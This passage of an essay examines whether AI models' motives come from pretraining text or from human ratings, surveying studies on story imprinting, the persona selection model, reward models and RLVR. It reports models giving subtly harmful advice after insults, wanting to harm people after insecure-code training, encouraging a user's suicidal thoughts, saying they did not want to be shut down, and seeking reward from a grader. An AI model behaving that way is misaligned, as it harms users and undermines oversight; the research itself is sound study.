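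This is a good argument against assuming that a whole network must come to resemble a typical person. But drunkenness suits the argument because it makes prediction harder, which curiosity and persistence don't obviously do. Much of the argument also concerns whether the anger is real inside the network, which doesn't matter if we judge motivation by its role. If a model plays a curious character, and the character's curiosity determines which questions it asks and how long it pursues them, then curiosity functions as a motive in that conversation.

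Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that the motive lasts only as long as the performance, just as an actress who has played a drunk all evening can drive home safely. So we need to know whether motives from human text affect a model's behaviour outside the kind of text where it learned them.

### Stories that changed an assistant's choices

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training models on short stories about people. In one experiment, a character helped someone with a spreadsheet, and the narration hinted at how the character felt about it. For example, one helper's fingers paused mid-keystroke at the mention of the task. The characters gave good advice whether or not they seemed to like the work. They never stated a preference, and the researchers removed any story in which either of two AI judges found one.

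Researchers trained copies of Kimi-K2.6, a post-trained model, on 4,000 stories each, then asked the copies to choose between tasks. In one set of stories, the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support. In another, the preferences were reversed.

| Training | Chose a spreadsheet over emotional support | Chose a logic puzzle over comforting films or books |
|---|---|---|
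| None | 36% | 38% |
| Stories with no hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The training consisted only of learning to produce the text of the stories, with no ratings or rewards. Yet it changed what the assistant chose in ordinary conversation, and the change extended to puzzles that weren't in the stories. This result is close to the evidence required to support the pretraining objection.

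A second experiment produced something like spite. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. The original model did so in 0.3% of the conversations with insults.

Assistants also took more from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters had another, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The pattern largely held when the researchers used example dialogues to make a base model play a helpful or a dismissive character, so it doesn't depend on anyone having rated the model's answers.

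Still, these experiments used concentrated sets of artificial stories, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the base model's stories with text more like ordinary pretraining data. The spreadsheet experiment also measured choices, not how hard the assistant worked or how long it persisted. For real pretraining text, *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated which documents had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

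### The persona selection model

Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic offer a more general theory, the persona selection model, of how human characters affect an assistant. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and his colleagues acknowledge that the idea is older than the name.

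*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the claim about pretraining text in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, so its values come from what those fragments contain. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) infers that a base model should already have all the ingredients of the finished character.

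According to the theory, a rater's choice works as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. If a rater prefers the reply that says a business plan will lose money, training on that reply strengthens honesty in general, because an honest adviser would be likely to give it. The training also strengthens whatever else the pretraining text associates with honest advisers, so the model may acquire traits that no rater considered.

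Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest this happened because slipping security holes into someone's program is evidence of a malicious character. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then just following instructions. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

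Assistants also behave like people in ways that nobody seems to have rewarded. One Claude model running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. According to Anthropic's short summary of the *persona selection model*, human-like behaviour appears to be the default rather than something developers have to instil.

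### Evidence from the models' internal activity

If post-training built the Assistant from scratch, its internal representation might have little in common with those of human characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between the two in three open models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in character. They calculated the average pattern of network activity during the answers for each role, then looked for the main ways in which these patterns differed.

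The largest difference among the roles was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant were at one end, with the ordinary Assistant close to them, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average pattern and the average over the other roles.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this axis came from post-training by taking it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and adding it to the internal activity of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made them more likely to write as therapists or consultants, and less likely to mention a religious purpose. They also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant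 comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

In Llama, adding the axis made the base model less likely to describe itself as creative, curious or open-minded. Pretraining text may therefore supply a curious character that post-training partly selects against, which bears on necessity claims about curiosity. However, a base model's description of itself is weak evidence about a drive, and Gemma didn't show the same change.

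The selected character isn't very stable either. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. If a model's motive to help weakens when a user most needs help, it probably isn't care.

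Persona vectors provide similar evidence for single traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers average a model's activity when it shows a trait, then subtract its average activity when it doesn't. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that these vectors govern changes in traits such as sycophancy, whether the changes come from a prompt or from further training. The vector for "evil" breaks down into components for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are also active when the model processes pretraining text about those things.

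Base models also seem to represent emotions as well as finished assistants do. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity detected emotion equally well in base models and in versions trained to follow instructions. This result concerns only representation, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it. The experiments that add or subtract a pattern are a harder test for their view, because they show that patterns associated with human characters affect what the assistant does. But this evidence may overrepresent patterns left over from pretraining. Marks and colleagues warn that these patterns may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make researchers more likely to find them.

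### How much the character explains

Assistants also do things that no ordinary person would. Some have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that the equation was correct but answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself. Some near-gibberish strings can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the language model failing to portray the assistant character accurately, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who believes the same.

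That explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but the theory becomes hard to refute if every inhuman behaviour can count as a failed portrayal. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory, though such text may be difficult to tell apart from a mistake.

*Story Imprinting* raises a different problem, because the assistant picked up a habit from stories about Alex and John, which gave the model no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. The habit, mentioning bees when told not to do something, doesn't belong to any recognisable character either. This looks less like selecting a character and more like reusing a pattern wherever the model's internal state is similar enough. Prediction can still carry traits over in this way, even if the model hasn't settled on one character.

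Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is, and describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the language model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Researchers call this agent a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. At the other extreme, the language model is like an operating system that has no goals of its own and runs characters that do.

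Suppose an AI model has a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run, and developers train the model to keep users engaged. The router might learn to switch characters whenever a user seemed to lose interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it. That motive would come from the training signal and not from human writing, so the feedback objection could be right about it even if the pretraining objection were right about everything else.

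The most informative reported test involves a coin flip. A user offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on the result. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The user's message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, the model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

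The model had to write the user's words, so its preference affected text that wasn't the Assistant's to write. This is some evidence against the idea that the preference exists only while the model plays the Assistant. The test also counts against the strongest form of the pretraining objection, which holds that a base model already has drives of its own. The base model can write about people with strong preferences, but it showed none in this test until post-training.

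The result doesn't show which part of post-training mattered, and Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for it. The language model may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant prefers, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They also cite studies that found some internal features only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

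More post-training could make the theory less accurate. A commenter on the forum version, *the persona selection model*, expects heavy reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant rather than replace it with another character. The Assistant's motives would still have originated with human writers, but they might no longer resemble those of anyone in the pretraining text.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

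The two objections concern different influences on the assistant. Pretraining text supplies the characters, and raters choose among them. These influences overlap, though, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has also been shaped by pretraining.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, six of which started from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models. They used 54 prompts, half of them variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They compared how each model ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list contains agency words, such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual goals, and the other contains communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

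For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Both groups still averaged more communion words than agency words in their top 10, with 5 versus 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 versus 2.33 for the Llama-based models.

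The same split appeared in the language models themselves. In both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, Llama was relatively more likely to answer with agency words and Gemma with communion words. Christian and colleagues also used the link between probabilities and rewards that DPO relies on to calculate what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. In all 21 pairings they tried, that reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap tended to be larger for larger models.

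Existing reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own with identical data and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. How far it narrowed depended on the amount of data and the models involved:

| Reward models | Comparisons used in training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | About 77,000 | Smaller, but stable from about a third of the way through |
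| Llama and Gemma | About 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen and either of the others | About 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Still large |

So it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce one difference between two starting models. The last result may be a special case, because the other team used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values.

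These findings come mostly from one-word answers, and the models the researchers trained themselves were small. Those models also started from instruction-tuned versions, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference, although the pretrained versions showed the same split. A high score for "love" also doesn't mean that a reward model loves anything. But when the raters' verdicts are identical and the scores still differ, the verdicts can't explain the difference.

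### Honesty and kindness during post-training

The starting model also has a lasting effect on how finished assistants balance competing values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied the choice between honesty and kindness when, for example, a friend asks what you think of their cake. They told each model the speaker's true rating, from one to five stars, and had it choose among eight replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind about a one-star cake tend to choose something like "not amazing".

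The researchers estimated from each language model's choices how much weight it gave to three aims: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and coming across as a particular kind of speaker. They used a mathematical model that psychologists had developed to explain politeness in people. A good fit means that the language model chooses as someone with those aims would, but it doesn't establish that the language model has them.

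Murthy and colleagues repeated the test throughout post-training in eight set-ups, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two sets of feedback and two training methods. The feedback came from HH-RLHF, which records human choices, and UltraFeedback, which is synthetic. The training methods were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model.

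Training on UltraFeedback led the models to give more weight to conveying the truth, while HH-RLHF led them to give more weight to the listener's feelings. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. But the feedback only shifted Qwen and Llama from where each had started and didn't make them converge. With either dataset and either method, Qwen gave more weight than Llama to conveying the truth and less to how the model itself came across.

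In one exception, all the models ended up with a similar balance between seeming truthful and seeming kind after PPO, while after DPO Qwen appeared almost wholly concerned with seeming truthful. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is based on Llama and is one of the ten that Christian and colleagues tested. Sharing a reward model may have made the models more alike, although the study didn't test this. If so, a Qwen assistant got some of its values from Llama's pretraining, through the reward model's scores.

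Both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of earlier post-training. Preference training also lasted only one pass through the data, and longer training might have reduced the difference. The evidence that the starting model has a lasting influence is therefore only suggestive, but it agrees with what Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

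### Independent arguments with mixed causes

The two objections are logically independent. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that prediction gives a model no human motives, ratings could still teach it to favour some answers over others. And prediction could make a model curious even if no rater ever scored it. Someone who cites an assistant as a mind without human motivation has to answer both objections, while someone who cites a base model has to answer only the one about pretraining.

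In an actual assistant, though, the causes are hard to separate. The formula for the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Pretraining affects both how often the starting model gives the candid reply to the business plan and how the reward model scores that reply.

The 70–30 split among raters fixes the score gap at 0.85 only for replies like those they compared. For an unfamiliar plan, the reward model has to generalise, and one with an inherited leaning towards warmth might produce a gap of only 0.5. Suppose also that a different starting model gives the candid reply 40% of the time instead of 20%. With β at 0.5, the results would be:

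| Candid before training | Score gap | Candid after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 64% |

The same raters make the same choices in every row, yet the assistant's candour ranges from 40% to 78%. The effect of the ratings depends on what the starting model would have done without them. It would therefore be misleading to credit the raters with all of the assistant's motivation to be candid, or to divide the credit into fixed shares for text and feedback.

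Human feedback can also influence pretraining. Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier chatbots now enters the data for new models and seems to affect the characters those models play. Raters helped shape how the earlier chatbots wrote, so a new base model may have absorbed some of the raters' preferences by predicting text, even though nobody has rated its answers.

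## What remains when human ratings are removed

Ratings and pretraining text are hard to separate inside a finished assistant, but some capable systems never had any ratings, which makes it possible to test whether an ability depends on them. Suppose someone claims that writing a working program requires human motivation, and a critic points to an assistant that writes programs. The claim's defender can raise the feedback objection, that raters gave the assistant the motivation it needed. If an unrated system can write the same program, the ability does not require ratings, and the defender has to find another source for the motivation.

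Removing human ratings can show that an ability doesn't depend on motivation supplied by the ratings, but it can't show that an ability does. If the ability disappears, the ratings may have supplied motivation, or they may have taught the model something more mundane, such as how to lay out an answer.

Developers have gone without human ratings in at least four ways, and people still contribute something in each:

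| System | What developers leave out | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a prompt | All post-training | Pretraining text, the prompt and any tools |
| Assistant trained on AI feedback | Raters' verdicts on some or all replies | Pretraining text and written principles |
| Base model trained on checkable answers | Ratings and example answers | Pretraining text, problems, and answer keys or tests |
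| AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Ratings, human text and human games | The rules of the game |

### Base models at work

Researchers often credit post-training for models' ability to use tools over many steps, since little pretraining text looks like an AI agent's log. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving base models a light harness, made up of a simple prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted commands. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions. On one set of tasks, the harness raised the average success rate of eight base models from 6% to 16%, so part of their apparent inability was a matter of format.

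On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Google's Gemma 4 31B had 128 attempts at each task:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 0% of tasks | 26% of tasks |
| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44% |

The post-trained model is much more dependable, but the base model can complete far more of the tasks at least once. Oh et al. turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for this comparison, so the difference might be smaller in normal use.

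An ability that shows up in a few attempts out of 128 is useful only if something identifies the successful attempts, as the shop's software does here. The base model produces good outcomes but doesn't rank them above bad ones, so the ranking that Ma and Narayanan consider essential to intelligence comes from outside the model.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled answers using only the base model's own probabilities. Their method aims to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It repeatedly returns to a random point in the answer, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or discards the new version depending on how probable the old and new versions are.

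On 500 competition maths problems, the sampling method raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to 78.5%. The sampling method needed no ratings, rewards or further training, though it generated nearly nine times as much text as ordinary use. Simply making each choice of token less random raised accuracy to 69.0%.

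Likelihood can therefore stand in for quality to some extent, at least in mathematics, where sound reasoning is often more likely than any particular mistake. But favoring likely replies would make the advice on the business plan worse. If we treat each reply as a single text, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the starting model's rate of flattery from 80% to 99.6%. Raters, or something in their place, have to counteract this.

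Recent base models aren't a perfectly clean case either, because their pretraining text may include answers from earlier chatbots that raters helped to shape.

### AI judges with written principles

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model, rather than a person, compares the replies. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Models use written principles to criticise and revise their own replies and to judge which of two replies is better. In the original version, AI feedback was used for harmlessness, but human ratings were still used for helpfulness.

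Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, report that AI feedback costs much less than human ratings and performs about as well. They still describe RLHF as the dominant method for aligning models with what people want.

Suppose one of the principles is to warn users about serious flaws, and an AI judge picks the candid reply to the business plan every time. This removes the 70–30 split among raters, but a person still decided that candour matters more than encouragement. The judge applies the company's instructions, as a rater does in Coyne's extension model. Its developers may also have trained it with RLHF, in which case human raters' preferences reach the assistant through the judge.

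AI feedback can change what a model favours. In Murthy and colleagues' experiments, training on synthetic feedback made models give more weight to conveying the truth. So an AI judge can replace human raters in assessing individual replies. But the system still depends on human evaluation, because people wrote the standards and much of the text from which the judge learned to apply them.

### Answers that a program can check

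Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program, which might compare a final answer with an answer key or run tests on software. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as working without human feedback, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant way to post-train reasoning models.

The standard early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek applied this training directly to a base model, without ratings or example answers. As *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains, DeepSeek's method rewards a correct final answer and adherence to the required format separately, but does not grade the reasoning. The models still learned to check their own work and reflect on it. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that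 models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans".

The training step is the same as in RLHF, except that a correct attempt might score 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of how appealing the answer is.

Few finished assistants have been trained only this way. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that models that get a lot of this training still use a lot of RLHF. A program can check the sums in a business plan, but it can't easily check whether the advice is tactful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero passes the removal test for mathematics, but that doesn't show that an assistant's manner could be trained without human ratings.

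### A player with no human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, uses no human text either. It starts with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and a network with random weights. The network estimates which moves are promising and who will win, and a search uses those estimates to look ahead. The program plays against itself, then uses the results to improve the network. It reached superhuman strength without learning from human games.

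AlphaZero is the cleanest of the four cases because neither the feedback objection nor the pretraining objection applies to it. It is also the narrowest. AlphaZero only plays board games, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence needs human motivation. One of Byrnes's commenters warns against generalising from Go, which has features that many other activities lack. For example, a program can play millions of games of Go and always tell who won, which isn't possible with running a business.

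A comment on the forum LessWrong, *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, argues that in theory this kind of training could teach mathematics to a language model that had never seen any text. In practice, rewards would be too rare. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt at a problem fails, no score is above or below the group's average, so the rewards give the training no direction. An untrained model produces random tokens and would fail almost every time. Pretraining gives language models enough ability to earn their first rewards.

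### Where language models' abilities come from

Researchers disagree about how much of the ability comes from pretraining. Byrnes writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that language models get their capabilities "almost entirely" from it. If he is right, models trained without human ratings keep their abilities mainly because they learned them from people's writing. If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds abilities, some of what these models can do comes from neither human ratings nor human writing.

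Byrnes cites Karan and Du's result and two other studies from 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted how many problems a model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. Models trained by RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR-trained version after 128 attempts.

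Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's correct answers. *What Broke & Why* reports a similar but much smaller test, in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19.

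Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid in which a base model wrote the text. They steered it by adding patterns that trigger behaviours such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step, and used a trained model's internal activity to determine when to add them. Steering about 5–12% of the tokens closed roughly 76% of the gap between base models and those trained by reinforcement learning. The same method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning.

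These studies make a good case that much of the reasoning was already in the base model. They provide less evidence about motivation. Knowing when to check a result or try another approach helps direct and sustain the pursuit of an answer, so reinforcement learning could add motivation even if it adds few new skills. In a newer post, *llms are still mostly powered by imitative learning not rl*, Byrnes argues that an hour of computing conveys far less information in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning. A commenter responds that a model's goals and dispositions may take very little information to specify, yet matter more than all its facts about, for example, pastry shops.

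The best evidence against Byrnes's view of capabilities comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026). In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, they trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they could solve 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

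Wang and colleagues explain this with multiplication. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes all five steps of a task only 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. Improving existing skills can therefore turn a task that the model almost never completes into one that it completes regularly.

Nvidia's developers reported that ProRL, a longer training method, produced solutions that were entirely absent from the base model. Byrnes suggests that the model might have needed to take 20 correct steps in a row, and that training might have raised its chance of taking each one from 10% to 95%. The base model would then never succeed in practice, while the trained model would succeed about 36% of the time. Byrnes doesn't think that improvement counts as a new path to a solution.

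He is right that the steps aren't new, but people usually consider it an ability to combine familiar steps reliably. Someone can know how every chess piece moves and still not be able to play a good game.

The other new results are more mixed. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to search for information. They tested it on 100 questions in which the second search depended on what the first one found. Within 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions and the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. On mathematics without a search tool, both models solved 84 of 100 problems.

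Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8 points. The method focuses on problems at the edge of a model's ability and begins each of three rounds with a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them. Those few dozen solutions may have given the model what it couldn't find through reinforcement learning alone.

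In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. In experiments with three small models, some versions could reliably perform every step of a task but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to start the learning. This view fits the other results better than a general rule that reinforcement learning does or doesn't create abilities.

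None of these studies shows the limits of what the best systems of late 2026 can do. They used fairly small models, and language models have since settled open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. Byrnes replies that mathematicians could quickly follow the unit distance result using concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero learned Go without any human concepts. That is a fair point about the concepts, but nobody had written the proof before, so the model can't have simply reproduced it. It is also hard to see how raters' preferences between chat replies could have supplied it.

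Both sides agree that human ratings aren't the main source of these abilities, which is all the removal test requires. But earlier human ratings may have influenced some of the results, because Zhai and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions, as did Wang and colleagues in most cases. Yue and colleagues' maths comparisons are a cleaner test, because the reinforcement learning started directly from base models.

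### The people who choose the task

A defender of the feedback objection can reply that without raters, human valuation still enters training at an earlier stage. People decided that AlphaZero should try to win, wrote the principles for the AI judge and picked the maths problems.

All of that is true, but the same reasoning applies to a thermostat, because someone decided at what temperature it should turn off the heating. If such choices count as human valuation, every designed machine contains it, and the objection is no longer specific to assistants. No artificial system could then be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs human valuation, however the system worked. The reply also confuses the designer's motivation with the machine's, since a mousetrap does not want fewer mice just because its maker does.

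A narrower version is more plausible. It counts human valuation only where people's preferences determine which outputs training treats as good or bad. We can apply it by imagining the same task with people who have different preferences. If 30 of the 100 raters, instead of 70, preferred the candid reply about the business plan, the score gap would be −0.85 instead of 0.85. With β at 0.5, the assistant would be candid 4% of the time instead of 58%. Replacing the people who wrote an AI judge's principles could have a similarly large effect. But different mathematicians would write the same answer key, and AlphaZero would learn the same game whoever typed in the rules.

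Software falls in between. Whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but a test might also require a payroll program to round in the employee's favour, which does reflect a preference. So the narrower version applies to an assistant's candour and tact and to some of its programming, but not to its arithmetic. Unlike the version that includes thermostats, it also keeps the feedback objection a substantive claim about assistants.

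### Reward without raters

Training without human ratings still uses reward. A maths checker scores a correct answer above a wrong one, and AlphaZero's training rewards winning over losing. If evaluative motivation is defined by its role, systems trained in these ways can have it, even though no human preference decided which outputs were good. They can also become reward-seeking, as o3's behaviour towards an automated grader suggests.

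These cases therefore count against the claim that such abilities need motivation from human raters. They don't count against Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence needs some ranking of outcomes as better or worse, since AlphaZero has one. AlphaZero also isn't a clear counterexample to claims about curiosity, because its search gives extra weight to moves it has rarely tried. This does part of what Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive does early in learning.

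The prompted base model comes closest to working without reward, because it was trained only on prediction. Its behaviour can still be goal-directed. Byrnes points out that a base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and that once a model has tools, the same kind of prediction can become an action. Oh and colleagues' harness similarly turns predictions into purchases. Any motive the base model may have while shopping did not come from raters.

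## Whether borrowed motivation is motivation

A critic could accept that raters' choices gave an assistant a tendency to favour candid advice, but deny that this tendency is motivation, or that it is the assistant's own, because other people put it there. If the critic is right, the assistant is still a capable system without motivation, and the feedback objection fails.

### How models rate, choose and carry out tasks

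Nahum and colleagues found that models tend to choose the tasks they rate as more motivating. They tested five post-trained models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral. Each model rated 1,305 short tasks twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The second rating typically differed from the first by about 5 points out of 100, though Llama's differed by 16.

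In separate sessions, the models chose between the tasks in 1,500 pairs and made each choice twice. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly. The models expected to carry out the task they chose, but the researchers stopped them before they started.

Higher ratings also went with better work. Another language model graded the work, and its overall scores correlated with the ratings at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked about motivation. Squaring those correlations shows that the ratings account for about 11–17% of the variation in the scores. Nahum and colleagues say studies of people find correlations of a similar size.

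A model with no motivation could produce this pattern by giving high ratings to tasks it is good at. When the models broke their ratings down, their scores for interest, challenge and value tended to rise and fall together, as did those for a sense of mastery and a lack of fear. Both groups of scores were correlated with the overall rating. The words that distinguished the lowest ratings included "tedious" and "chore", but also "illegal" and "capable". So a model may give counting to a billion a low rating partly because it can't do it.

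The researchers avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and putting one of ten short messages before it, such as a promise of $1,000 or a threat of punishment. Encouraging messages raised the ratings but had mixed effects on the work, while discouraging ones lowered the ratings, the effort and the quality. In every model but Llama, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of earning it, much as people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

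This is better evidence that something like motivation affects what the models do. But one of the discouraging messages said "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction, so an assistant that only followed instructions would also try less hard after reading it.

Nahum and colleagues then asked 162 people to rate how motivated either a typical human or a typical AI system would be to do some of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated with both sets of human judgements, at 0.47 for the typical human and 0.39 for the typical AI, even though the two sets were not significantly correlated with each other. For example, people thought a human would be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter and an AI would not. The models' ratings of their own motivation to volunteer there were high, although they could not physically do the work.

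That answer looks like something a model learned from human writing. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the resemblance to human motivation may come mainly from text, and the resemblance to what people expect of AI from later training. They did not test this and leave open whether pretraining, instruction training or reinforcement learning produced the patterns. They conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about an inner state.

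### Preferences without wants

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They write that language models "don't actually want anything: they aren't sentient", but that human text and feedback give them tendencies similar to preferences.

To measure these tendencies, they had open models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but most of the models offered close to half. Economists often describe such behaviour with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For a player who has at least as much as the other, it is:

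Utility = own money − β × (own money − other's money)

Here β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. If a player with a β of 0.6 divides $100, keeping all of it has a utility of 100 − 60 = 40, while an even split has a utility of 50. If β is 0.3, keeping everything has a utility of 70, which is better than an even split. An even split is best whenever β is above 0.5. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people in experiments typically do.

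The preference was fragile, though. When the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves, and switching from the first person to the third also changed the results. In a simulated job search, where a model had to accept an offer or wait for a better one, its choices were harder to explain with a consistent preference. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned research on such games, so a model may have split the money evenly because it recognised the experiment.

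Nahum and colleagues and Cook and colleagues describe their results differently, but both find that models make orderly choices that a change of wording can shift. They disagree about whether to call this motivation. Cook and colleagues refuse because the models aren't sentient, but that reason works only if wanting requires feeling, which many philosophers deny.

### Four accounts of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it and keep thinking about it until she does. Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) describes a dispute about which of these effects are part of what a desire is and which merely tend to come with one.

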